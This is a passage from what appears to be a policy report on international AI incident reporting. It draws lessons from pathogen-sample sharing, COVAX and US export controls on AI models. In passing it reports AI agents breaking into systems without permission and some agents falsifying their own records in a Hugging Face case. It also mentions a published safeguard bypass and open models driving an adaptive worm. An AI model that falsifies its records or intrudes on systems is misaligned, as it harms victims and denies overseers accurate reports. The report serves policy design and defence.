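| Victim notices and can tell whose agent it was | 10% | 30% | Agent identification |
| Evaluator finds it in the logs | 20% | 30% | Preserved logs |
| Employee tells an authority | 5% | 20% | Protected disclosure |
| Journalist or researcher uncovers it | 10% | 10% | None |
| All routes together | 38% | 65% | All three |

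In the starting case of the reporting inequality, a party gained by reporting only if the chance of discovery was at least 53%. In this example, none of the three measures would reach that threshold alone, but any two would. In practice, the routes are not independent, because journalists rely on employees and a single order can silence several people at once, as China's did. The chance of discovery would therefore rise by less than calculated here, and it would rise most with routes that no single company or government could close at the same time.

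Under *agent identification*, every request an AI agent sends to another computer carries a signed code. The developer would attach the code at a gateway that the agent cannot alter, and a website owner could look it up in a public register to find the developer's duty contact. The State Department could then have traced the first visa application in May. Identification would have helped less with Gemini's break-ins, because the internet access was a mistake and the machines may have had no such gateway. Testing firms such as Irregular would therefore have to register too. Developers may resist, because some websites would block every agent that identified itself.

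Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger gap. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers cannot observe what happens to these models once they are downloaded. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. An attacker running an open model will not sign its traffic or keep logs for inspectors. Matias and Zhang argue that every business along the chain should report incidents, which would include companies that host models and companies that build products on them.

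*Preserved logs* matter because incidents can take months to discover. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, so a company that deleted test records after six months would have lost the evidence. The October US guidance, as Hoefer describes it, calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. These measures would also help when agents falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face case.

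Lawyers, however, discourage such records because claimants can obtain them in court. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the founder of the public AI Incident Database, therefore advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This may make products safer, but an outsider who later looks for the incident could find only a changed requirement. A drafter can require companies to keep the raw logs in all cases and give legal protection to the analysis, as the safe harbour does.

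*Protected disclosure* means that an employer may not punish someone for passing on a warning. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. This protection does not cover engineers with other duties or contractors such as Irregular. It might not cover a warning about the Hugging Face hack either, since the state found that the hack did not meet the law's threshold. EU rules protect a wider group, including contractors, and in some emergencies also protect people who go public.

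Neither law was written for an engineer in San Francisco who wants to warn a hospital in Manila. That engineer would be in roughly Zhang's position, with urgent information for a colleague abroad and no permission to share it. Participating countries could each list the others' duty offices as lawful recipients of a short warning giving the time, the target and whether the agent is still active. Employees would have to send the same warning to their own country's duty office, and would lose protection if they attached logs or attack methods. China is unlikely to sign this, and the United States may refuse to let its companies' staff write to Beijing, so a smaller group of countries would have to start.

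Outsiders also make mistakes and can do damage. The early SARS rumour in Wuhan was wrong about the virus, and OpenAI could not confirm researchers' claims about its agents and RubyGems. A published log of a break-in could also help the next attacker. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Outsiders who find an AI incident could wait as long before publishing the method, provided they are allowed to warn the victim at once.

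Drafters can tell that the outside routes are closing when evaluators' reports arrive later and with more removed, when departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, or when nearly every known incident comes from the developer's own announcement. The last sign could also mean that developers are reporting everything promptly. To find out which is happening, a duty office could arrange for a few agents to make harmless, pre-agreed intrusions into volunteers' systems and count how many of them anyone outside the developer notices.

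## Give something back to those who report

Evaluators, employees and journalists make silence riskier. A drafter can also make reporting more worthwhile by raising *B*, the benefit to the reporting party. The African meningitis data suggested that aid changes reporting more reliably than punishment does. Since bird flu in Indonesia almost twenty years ago, health negotiators have argued about what that aid should be and whether the reporting party should have a firm claim to it before sharing anything.

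### Indonesia's bird-flu samples

Between July 2005 and December 2007, Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, the most in the world, and 81% of the patients died, according to Hong's *Viral Sovereignty*. Indonesian specialists sent specimens to a laboratory in Jakarta and to others abroad. The WHO ran a network of laboratories that analysed flu viruses, and drug companies could get samples from it for free.

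Late in 2006, Indonesia's government was angry to learn that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* recounts that the WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of the network's samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia stopped sending samples. An official quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (2007) complained that poor countries had no guarantee of vaccine, because factories could make only a small fraction of what the world would need.

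The WHO's first offers were mostly procedural. It promised a regional meeting on fair access to vaccines (UN News, *Indonesia to resume supplying UN health agency with bird flu virus samples*). After a second round of talks, in Jakarta, a WHO official said the WHO and Indonesia had "struck a balance" (UN News, *Indonesia, UN reach accord on bird flu virus samples and vaccine access*). Indonesia still withheld samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing only in September (*Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*). The WHO's members later agreed to create a stockpile of H5N1 vaccine, but *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* records that they still had no wider deal after the swine flu pandemic of 2009.

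In April 2008 the American health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of holding out for royalties. An adviser to Indonesia's health minister replied that the country wanted a system that would give developing countries access to pandemic vaccines, rather than money. The adviser suggested a multilateral trust that could buy in bulk or negotiate lower prices for poorer countries, Taipei Times (2008) reported. The WHO could not grant this by itself, because companies owned the vaccine.

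Indonesia kept reporting human cases while it withheld virus samples. The dispute therefore cut off technical data but not warnings, as the separate estimates for each kind of information would predict. Drug companies can turn virus samples into products but have little use for case counts.

### The contracts of 2011

The WHO's member states settled the dispute in May 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It is not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it. Its force comes from two standard contracts:

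- *Between laboratories in the WHO's network.* They may pass samples to one another, must credit the laboratory that supplied them, and should not seek patents on the samples.
- *Between the WHO and anyone outside the network who receives samples.* A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as the vaccine leaves the factory, or reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. It can make similar promises about antiviral drugs, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Makers of other products, such as tests, choose one commitment, and universities need only consider contributing.

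Companies that use the network also owe a combined contribution of $28 million a year, whether or not there is a pandemic. That is about half of what the network cost to run when the framework began. Most of the money pays for laboratories and surveillance in countries that lack them, and the WHO keeps some for emergencies.

The framework therefore gives the supplier two things in return. One is a claim on products during a crisis, written into a contract the company signed beforehand. The other is better laboratories now, which make the next outbreak easier to detect.

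There has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether the contracts will hold in the next one. They also cover only influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and they apply to physical samples. A company that builds its vaccine from a downloaded genetic sequence may never need a sample, so it may never sign. The framework did not cover coronaviruses, so COVAX had to bargain for vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

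### Why the annex is late

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 extends the bargain to other pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are to give the WHO access to 20% of their production as they make it, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Companies that do not participate owe nothing, so if participants made 60% of the world's supply (an illustrative figure), the WHO would have access to 12% of the total.

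These promises have no effect yet. The agreement cannot open for signature until the WHO's members adopt the PABS annex, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). They were supposed to do that in May 2026. A 17-page draft dated 29 April had 450 pairs of brackets around disputed wording, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026). Negotiators disagreed about what manufacturers owe (money, licences, training or only products), whether they owe it before an emergency is declared, and which materials count.

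The hardest question was whether a company must sign a binding contract before it receives anything. More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, blame the delay mainly on rich countries' reluctance to accept such contracts. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on the side of developing countries, but more neutral accounts also put contracts at the centre of the dispute. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year and told them to include legally binding contracts in the result.

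The November 2026 session ended without a deal, though the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable movement on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). It was the ninth round since July 2025. Three more are due between January and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

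### The African and European models

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, compares two designs that have been under consideration since July 2026. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, recognised databases, legally binding contracts, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to the data made from it. They differ on who controls the data and when a user starts to owe something.

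| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data stay | With the country or a regional centre | In existing databases, some of them open |
| How a user gets in | Registers once, then accepts any terms the holder adds | By different routes, open or registered |
| What leaves the holder | Only the results of an analysis | The data, on some routes |
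| When a manufacturer owes benefits | It signs a contract with the WHO before access | Depends on the type of user and on whether there is an emergency |
| Main objection | Could slow research | A company can take the open route and owe nothing |

In a proposal described in Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, the Africa Group responds to the charge of slowness by citing a genomic data system across 22 European countries that can answer a query in about 5 to 30 minutes. That figure covers the computing but not the time a company's lawyers need to accept a contract or a small ministry needs to approve its own extra terms. Researchers fear delays of that kind most.

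The EU's model fits what scientists already do, since many laboratories post sequences to several databases. But it also has the same gap as the 2011 framework. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*, reports that the EU's plan would let countries share material outside the WHO system on terms they agree themselves, and that Algeria, speaking for the African states, criticised such parallel channels.

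### Contracts first or data first

Developing countries base their case on the commitment problem. Once a sequence is public, its supplier has nothing left to bargain with, and a company that promised vaccine in general terms can sell its first doses to whoever pays most. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan report that Namibia's delegate objected to a text in which countries "shall" share pathogens while benefits come as "options" or "where available". Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that Caribbean states asked for benefits that would not depend on improvised negotiations during a pandemic.

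Their refusal is also a practical threat. At the September session, some governments proposed that countries notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. A delegate from a developing country replied that such countries could not accept a duty to share samples and sequences without contracts and early benefits (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO*). Pakistan made the same point more gently in November: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

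Cullinan (2026) reports in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* that the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called this approach "transactional" and unlikely to give good results. The EU and other rich countries also warned that contracts covering every user from the start of research would burden small firms and push scientists to bypass the system. In *Access to pathogens*, IFPMA, the drug industry's international association, argues that scientists who have to negotiate for samples cannot start work in time. Fletcher (2023) notes in *Pathogen Sharing* that the first COVID-19 vaccines went into production 66 days after the virus's sequence appeared online, with no contract to delay them.

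The industry has an obvious interest in free raw material, but the delays are real. In 2016, Brazilian law on access to genetic resources held up foreign researchers' work on Zika samples. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, the negotiations became pointless when the virus reached Puerto Rico and American scientists could collect it there. Brazil lost its leverage and gained little from its rules.

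Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to medicines, proposes letting pathogen data flow freely and attaching the duty to the sale of the product instead. Any company that wanted to register or sell a pandemic vaccine would have to show a binding agreement with the WHO on access. Governments would have to enforce this, and some would not. But it would remove the argument about delay, and a company could not avoid the duty by getting the sequence elsewhere.

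### Washington's separate deals

The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and has been making its own agreements, mainly with African governments, that offer health aid, usually over five years, in return for disease data and early access to samples. Kenya signed the first in December 2025, for up to $1.6 billion, and within days a Kenyan court suspended the parts on transferring health data. Under drafts reported at the time, countries would be asked to send samples and sequences within days of detecting an outbreak, and this commitment would last up to 25 years.

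In February 2026, Zimbabwe ended talks on a deal worth $367 million. A government spokesman said the country would have supplied samples over a long period with no guarantee of access to the resulting medicines. Indonesia had made nearly the same complaint. Other governments signed for good reasons. American aid pays for HIV treatment and clinics now, while the PABS annex, which is still unfinished, offers a share of future products.

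As a model for AI, these deals have the weakness that the yearly aid does not depend on any particular report, so a ministry's only extra reason to send an awkward sample is the fear of losing all of it. Washington could also cut the aid over an unrelated dispute. Medicines Law & Policy adds that such deals could create routes for sharing pathogen data outside whatever the WHO's members agree. The same could happen with AI if a large power offered a few governments privileged access to its models in exchange for exclusive incident data.

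### What an AI reporter could receive

The virus negotiators assume that a poor country has the data and a rich company has the remedy. In many AI incidents the developer has both, and the victim has little more than some odd entries in its server logs. The kind of return that is useful therefore depends on who is reporting.

| Return | Most useful to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about similar incidents | Everyone | Loses value within days |
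| A fix, or instructions for blocking the agent | Victims and makers of the affected software | Useless without staff to install it |
| Results of tests on other models for the same fault | Developers | Reveals rivals' weaknesses |
| Engineers who search systems and explain the logs | States without their own experts | Few people can do it |
| Early use of a new model to find weaknesses in one's own systems | States and operators of critical services | Scarce, and suppliers serve themselves first |

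States that host frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China, can question the company behind an incident and order it to act, so they need little technical help. They lack knowledge of what each other's models are doing, and some assurance that the other will not mistake an accident for an attack. When one of them shares a warning, the natural return is a warning of the same quality, which requires no fund or contract.

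Most other states, including Australia in the Medicare case, mainly suffer incidents caused by models trained elsewhere, so they cannot return a warning in kind. But they buy AI services, and they hold the victim's records, which the developer may need to reconstruct what its agent did. Following the federated model, they could offer access to those records without giving up patients' data. The records would stay on the victim's system, where the developer's engineers would search them after accepting written terms, and only the findings would leave. In return, the developer would owe the victim a list of everything the agent touched and a fix.

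Governments would have more influence over developers as buyers. Under a version of the Knowledge Ecology International proposal, governments in the arrangement would buy models only from developers that had signed a standard contract to help with incidents. A developer could ignore this demand from one small country, but probably not from thirty countries. The 2011 framework shows that such contracts can bind companies without a treaty, so an American developer could sign one under Singapore's pilot even if the US government did not join.

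Rewards for developers need more care than rewards for countries. A country does not choose to have an outbreak, but a developer can do a good deal to prevent an incident, so generous benefits would reward it for failing. It is safe enough to give a developer test results that help it find the same fault in its other models, but not free computing power or a rival's unpublished methods.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

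The Frontier Model Forum already runs a small exchange of this kind. Under the March 2025 agreement, its members exchange information, without payment, about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. Each member holds such information, so each can gain from the others.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the agreement in late 2025 and found the details of its implementation and use unclear. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many warnings members send, or whether a member that receives warnings but sends none loses anything.

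The institute also found no public sign that xAI, the developer of Grok, systematically shares incident data with other companies. For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, it listed duties to report to Chinese authorities, mostly about unlawful content, but no exchange with foreign companies. Z.ai told the institute that it had staff on duty around the clock, had tested withdrawing a model worldwide, and had a 24-hour line to government agencies for certain risks. If that is accurate, a Chinese company could answer a foreign enquiry within hours, but there is no permission to do so and no contact to call.

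Governments, hospitals and other victims are also outside the Forum, as are most testing firms and the companies that host open models. The Forum has reasons to stay small. Members speak more freely among a few companies they know, and exchanges between competitors can raise antitrust questions. But a flaw that six companies know about and fix in their own models may remain in a model that a ministry in Nairobi uses. The Forum could pass on the part of each notice that lists what to block, under the same rule that separates a warning from its method.

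### Pay for reports as well as membership

A benefit that members receive whether or not they report does not count toward *B*. Under the reporting inequality, with the starting case's loss of 100 and penalty of 50, a developer that gets nothing extra for reporting is better off reporting only if the chance of discovery is at least 0.67.

Suppose the arrangement can offer help worth an illustrative 30. If every member receives the help but loses it when caught hiding an incident, the penalty rises to 80 and the threshold falls to 0.56. If the help comes only with a report, the threshold falls further, to 0.47. Warnings cannot be made conditional on reports, however, because withholding an alert from a hospital whose government has sent none would harm patients who had no part in that decision.

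A draft could divide the returns accordingly:

- *Free to everyone, members or not:* warnings, and instructions for blocking an active agent.
- *Owed to whoever reports:* an answer within 72 hours saying whether others have seen the same thing, the fix when it exists, and engineers' time if the reporter asks for it. The developer's contract states these as duties, with dates.
- *Paid for by developers every year:* staff for duty offices in countries that cannot afford them. Thirty offices with five people each, at $100,000 a person, would cost $15 million. If six developers paid half, as flu companies do for their network, each would owe $1.25 million.
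- *Never a condition of the first notice:* any negotiation over terms. A reporter sends the warning at once, and the contract that both sides signed beforehand settles what it receives.

The last rule follows the developing countries' position on when to sign contracts and the scientists' position on when to share. It works only if the contracts exist before the incident, and the PABS talks show how long it can take to agree on them. A drafter who cannot wait could start with one standard contract for one kind of event, such as an AI agent entering a system without permission, as the flu framework did for one family of viruses.

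Indonesia's behaviour in 2007 suggests two warning signs. The first is that governments keep counting incidents but stop releasing the records behind them, probably because they think others are profiting from what they send. A privacy law can also be the reason, so the recipient should ask before it offers more. The second is that a member signs a side deal with a single developer or a large power, as Indonesia did with the American drug company Baxter in February 2007.

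## Promise access to models and computing power in a form that survives scarcity

In return for incident reports, a draft agreement might promise things that can run out, such as early use of a new model or time on advanced chips. A supplier may owe them to a dozen countries on the day its own government wants all of them. COVAX made the largest recent promise of this kind, and its record is detailed enough to show which parts of the promise failed.

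### How COVAX was meant to work

Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran COVAX with the WHO and CEPI, a foundation that pays for vaccine development. The plan had five steps:

1. Richer countries joined as self-financing members and paid in advance for the right to buy doses for their own people.
2. Donor governments and foundations paid for doses for 92 poorer economies.
3. COVAX used the combined money to order early from several manufacturers, because nobody knew which vaccines would work.
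4. As doses arrived, each country received them in proportion to its population until it could cover 20% of its people, starting with those at highest risk.
5. After that, countries facing the greatest threat would get more.

The goal was at least 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

COVAX offered rich countries a kind of insurance, because a government that had ordered only one vaccine would still get doses if that vaccine failed and another succeeded. But a rich government could insure itself by ordering from every promising company, and most did. Several vaccines then succeeded, so the failures COVAX had insured against mostly did not occur. Members still faced a shortage that affected all of them at once, and pooling orders does little about that unless members agree to wait their turn.

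### What arrived, and when

In April 2021 COVAX forecast how many doses it would have by certain dates. The delivery figures below are rounded.

| Date in 2021 | Forecast, running total | Delivered, running total | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | – | 35 million | – |
| End of June | – | 90 million | – |
| August | 835 million | 230 million | 28% |
| End of September | – | 310 million | – |
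| October | 1.4 billion | 420 million | 30% |
| December | 2.2 billion | 900 million | 41% |

About two thirds of the year's doses came in its last three months. At the end of June, rich countries had enough vaccine for 90% of their highest-priority groups, while low-income countries had received enough for 12% of theirs. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, so the promise was only partly kept, and late. A dose in December was of limited use to a health worker in Accra who needed one in April 2021, and late access to models or computing power would be of limited use to a country that needs to search its servers this week.

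### Why COVAX was late

Rich countries, with 1.2 billion people, ordered more than 7 billion vaccine doses in advance, nearly six per person. The EU alone ordered 2.6 billion for 447 million people. Ordering extra was partly sensible, because many candidates might have failed, but by mid-2021 several had worked and few governments released their surplus. Pfizer agreed to sell less than 2% of its supply to COVAX. Moderna had promised COVAX 34 million doses by November 2021 and delivered none.

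Rich members also weakened COVAX from inside. One interviewee in *Solidarity in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Rahman-Shepherd, Clift and colleagues, 2021), a study based on 61 interviews, explained that these members already had their own deals and insisted on being free to choose whether to buy through COVAX. COVAX therefore had less money and could not make firm orders, and manufacturers preferred customers who paid more for smaller volumes. The study also found that in June 2021 the G7 countries pledged to share roughly as many doses as COVAX owed to its mainly rich self-financing members.

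COVAX had raised $2 billion by November 2020, while the US government spent about $18 billion on vaccines that year. By June 2021 COVAX had $9.6 billion in pledges, but other buyers had already reserved the early vaccine output.

COVAX planned to get most of its doses for the first half of 2021 from one producer, the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. When infections surged in India, the government stopped exports from March until October. *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience during a Pandemic* (Bown, 2023) reports that the institute made over 600 million doses in those months and exported none. Bhutan had just given 90% of its adults a first dose in two weeks, using doses donated by India. It did not secure enough second doses until July, some of them from Denmark.

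India's halt explains much of the shortfall but not all of it. By October, COVAX was about a billion doses behind its forecast. Even if COVAX had received all of the 600 million doses, which was never the plan, it would still have been about 400 million behind. Novavax, another company COVAX had counted on, won its first authorisations only in the last two months of the year.

From late January 2021, companies needed permission to export COVID-19 vaccines from the EU. In March, Italy refused permission for 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. That was the only refusal, and the EU exported a great deal of vaccine, so the rule's direct effect on other countries' supply was small.

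*Priority orders in the United States.* The United States never formally banned vaccine exports, but its contracts under the Defense Production Act of 1950 required most suppliers to fill government orders of 100 million doses or more before serving anyone else, and to impose the same priority on their own suppliers. The EU and Indian manufacturers complained that the United States had banned exports of ingredients. Bown found no sign of such a ban in trade data, but American officials were rationing scarce inputs and knew little about what factories abroad needed.

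A priority system run by one government serves the users that government knows about. If officials in Washington had to ration computing power during a wave of AI-driven attacks, they would know which American hospitals were short of it, but they would not know about a hospital in Nairobi unless somebody had registered its needs beforehand.

### What the shortage cost in lives

Two modelling studies from 2022 give the most widely cited estimates. Watson and colleagues, in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, fitted a model of the epidemic to excess deaths in 185 countries. They estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. Vaccines would have prevented about 157,000 more deaths if every country had reached COVAX's goal of 20% coverage by the end of 2021, and about 599,000 more if every country had reached the WHO's goal of 40%.

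Moore and colleagues, in *Nature Medicine*, modelled what would have happened in 152 countries if the world had shared the available vaccine doses by need instead of wealth. They estimated 1.3 million fewer deaths by the end of 2021, or up to 3.8 million fewer if rich countries had also kept their other precautions for longer.

The gap between 157,000 and 3.8 million arises mostly because the studies modeled different scenarios. Watson and colleagues modeled raising poorer countries to a minimum level of vaccination without changing it elsewhere, while Moore and colleagues modeled moving doses from one country to another. Both studies assume that health services in poor countries could have given the extra doses on time, but some could not have, so the estimates are probably somewhat high for the effect of supply alone. Even the lowest estimate represents a heavy loss from missing a target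 that many African leaders had thought too modest.

### What companies licensed, pledged and kept secret

AstraZeneca went further than its main rivals by licensing the Serum Institute of India to produce its vaccine on a very large scale. But the licence was exclusive in certain territories, so when India stopped exports, no other company in those territories had the right to replace the lost supply.

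Moderna said in October 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. The company gave up little by this pledge, because a manufacturer also needed its production methods, which it did not share. Afrigen, a South African company in a WHO-backed programme, made a small laboratory batch of a similar vaccine from published information in early 2022, after the worst of the shortage. In March 2022 Moderna limited the pledge to 92 poorer economies.

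In May 2020 the WHO opened a pool through which companies could license their technology to manufacturers anywhere. Thirty countries supported it, none of them in the G7. By the end of 2021 no major company had contributed anything.

Having a vaccine factory in the country did not guarantee supply either. A factory in South Africa bottled millions of Johnson & Johnson doses that the company sent to Europe while South Africa was still waiting for most of its own order.

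Companies and governments also kept the terms of their contracts secret. According to Bown, the published versions of the American contracts are so heavily redacted that their details remain unknown. Buyers could not see their place in the queue. In January 2021 the EU and Britain both believed they had first claim on the same AstraZeneca doses. The EU's contract held the company to its "best reasonable efforts", and the European Commission sued. In June a Brussels court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses by late September, far fewer than the Commission had asked for. The EU was a rich buyer with a signed contract and good lawyers, and it got a partial remedy after months of shortage.

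### The dispute over politics and design

Shao (2025) argues in *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* that any government would have put its own people first, because governments answer to their own citizens and no higher authority can make them share. In this view, a country that secures doses early is doing its job, even if doctors would rightly give those doses to people at higher risk elsewhere. Shao expects vaccine nationalism whenever three conditions coincide: vaccines are scarce, governments treat the disease as a national security issue, and the whole world needs the vaccine at once. Condemnation doesn't change any of these, so Shao recommends removing one of them, mainly by producing more vaccines in more places.

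Others think a better-designed scheme would have done much better. The interviewee quoted by Rahman-Shepherd and colleagues thought such a scheme works best if it exists from the start and moves fast. On this view, COVAX was a reasonable idea, but it came after the bilateral deals, had too little money and let its richest members leave whenever they wanted.

India helps most to decide between them, because there the money came on time. CEPI and the Gates Foundation had helped pay for the Serum Institute's production before anybody knew whether the vaccine would work, under an agreement to supply COVAX. India's government had not invested at that stage, but when its own people were dying in large numbers, it kept the doses meant for COVAX. Bown thinks the decision may have been justified on health grounds but objects that India took doses somebody else had paid for.

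COVAX was so far back in the queue for vaccines because its money came late and membership was optional, but politics meant that even a good place in the queue was not enough. More money in early 2020 would have brought more doses sooner, especially if COVAX had spread it over factories in several countries, but it would not have kept Indian doses flowing in April 2021. A drafter should therefore assume that a host state in trouble will serve its own population first, and should choose terms that still provide some access when it does.

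### The case for national funding

Vaccine nationalism also had benefits. The US government backed seven candidates in 2020 and paid companies to build factories while trials were still running, so that doses would be ready as soon as regulators approved them. It lost most of the money it spent on candidates that regulators did not authorise in time. Other countries benefited from the US-funded trials because their own regulators could use the results.

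Bown uses an example from Athey and colleagues to show the value of speed. In it, a pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month. Building the vaccine factory during the trials instead of after them ends the pandemic three months sooner and saves $3 trillion. If vaccinating everyone takes 21 months, doubling the factory's size cuts this to ten and a half and saves even more. Without help, no company would risk building so early and at such a scale for a vaccine selling at $4 to $60 a course. A government that spends billions to help will want doses for its voters.

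The argument justifies early funding but not keeping the surplus. The United States could have bought the first doses, protected its own high-risk groups and then released the rest. Its early contract with Pfizer prevented this because the government had agreed not to resell the doses. A clause allowing resale would have cost almost nothing in July 2020. In July 2021 the government signed a different contract for 500 million doses to donate through COVAX.

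How a buyer spends its money also affects the buyers behind it in the queue. Suppose a factory makes 10 million doses a month, and two buyers want 60 million each (illustrative figures). If the first buyer orders only doses, its order is complete after six months and the second buyer's after twelve. If the first buyer pays for a second production line, output doubles and both orders are complete after six months. Bown's advice to contract for capacity follows from this. Britain did so for AstraZeneca's vaccine in 2020, while the EU mostly bought doses, which is one reason the EU's programme started more slowly.

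### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. The next day somebody published a method for getting past the model's safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals, inside the United States as well as abroad, from Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared online service, so it switched off both models for everyone. By several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

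About two weeks later, the government restored access for some American users. Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* described them as a small group of cybersecurity firms, while The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) counted more than 100 companies and institutions. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

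The government cut off every foreign customer within days of launch solely because it feared misuse. Unlike in vaccine nationalism, Shao's first condition, scarcity, did not hold. A model is software, and serving one more user in Manila takes only a little computing time from a user in Ohio. A drafter who prepares only for shortages would miss this risk.

American users regained access first, but only by a few days. One 18-day episode cannot show what the US government would do in a longer emergency.

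Europe protested the controls. According to Euronews' headline, the European Commission responded that they "should not be discriminatory". In Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the episode underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). Hosting would help only if control moved too, and South Africa's bottling plant had much the same problem. The June order applied to an American company's foreign users wherever they were, and an American company with a data centre in Vienna would still have to obey the next one.

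### Which allies get the models

Governments also began to bargain over access. In June, G7 leaders discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models, partly to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China, according to unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. By NATO's Ankara summit in July, Washington was deciding which allies could use the models best suited to cyber operations, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

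Britain's experience shows that a close alliance does not guarantee access to models. Its AI Security Institute had been testing American models before release, under arrangements with the developers. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this testing until the United States had reviewed the models. The reason given was that "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The firms did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, after the request, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. That makes the request a likelier reason for the restriction than the incident the institute had reported in August.

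The administration dropped the request within about three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, says developers may again share models early with the institute. Nobody had to break a contract or change a law to stop the testing or to start it again.

The institute's tests had already revealed one incident, so a host state that withdraws access for other reasons also removes one way for incidents to become known.

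### Chips, licences and booked capacity

Computing power depends on chips, and American rules govern the export of most advanced ones. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers and capped chips for the middle tier, and turned instead to licences and deals with individual governments. That November it approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A July 2025 executive order set up a programme to export American chips, models and software as packages.

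The US government can't easily take back chips already installed abroad under these deals. Future deliveries are less certain, because American export regulations let the Commerce Department revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. It used this power in May 2024 on licences to sell Intel and Qualcomm chips to the Chinese company Huawei. Allies have less reason to worry than Huawei did, but the same power covers licences for exports to them.

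Richer buyers are meanwhile reserving the factories' output. AI data centres need large numbers of memory chips, and locked-in orders for these resemble rich countries' vaccine orders in 2020. Orders that pay for new factories will benefit other buyers later, but orders that only reserve existing output make everyone else wait longer. In that case, a small country that wants its own chips for emergencies will pay more for them each year it delays.

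A pool of chips shared among countries works when accidents are independent. Suppose five countries share a block of chips large enough for one of them, and each has a 10% chance of needing it in a given month (illustrative figures). The chance that two or more need it in the same month is only about 8%. But if attackers exploit a flaw in software that all five use, all five need the chips in the same week, and four of them have to wait. COVAX had the same problem. A draft that relies on a pool should specify who goes first when everyone asks at once, and members should agree on the order before any of them knows whether it will benefit.

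### What stands behind a promise

Access promises differ most in what the user can still use after the supplier's government changes its mind.

| What backs the promise | COVID-19 example | AI example | Could the host state cut it off in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock the user owns and holds | Doses already delivered | Open models and chips on the user's own premises | No, though it can stop updates and spare parts |
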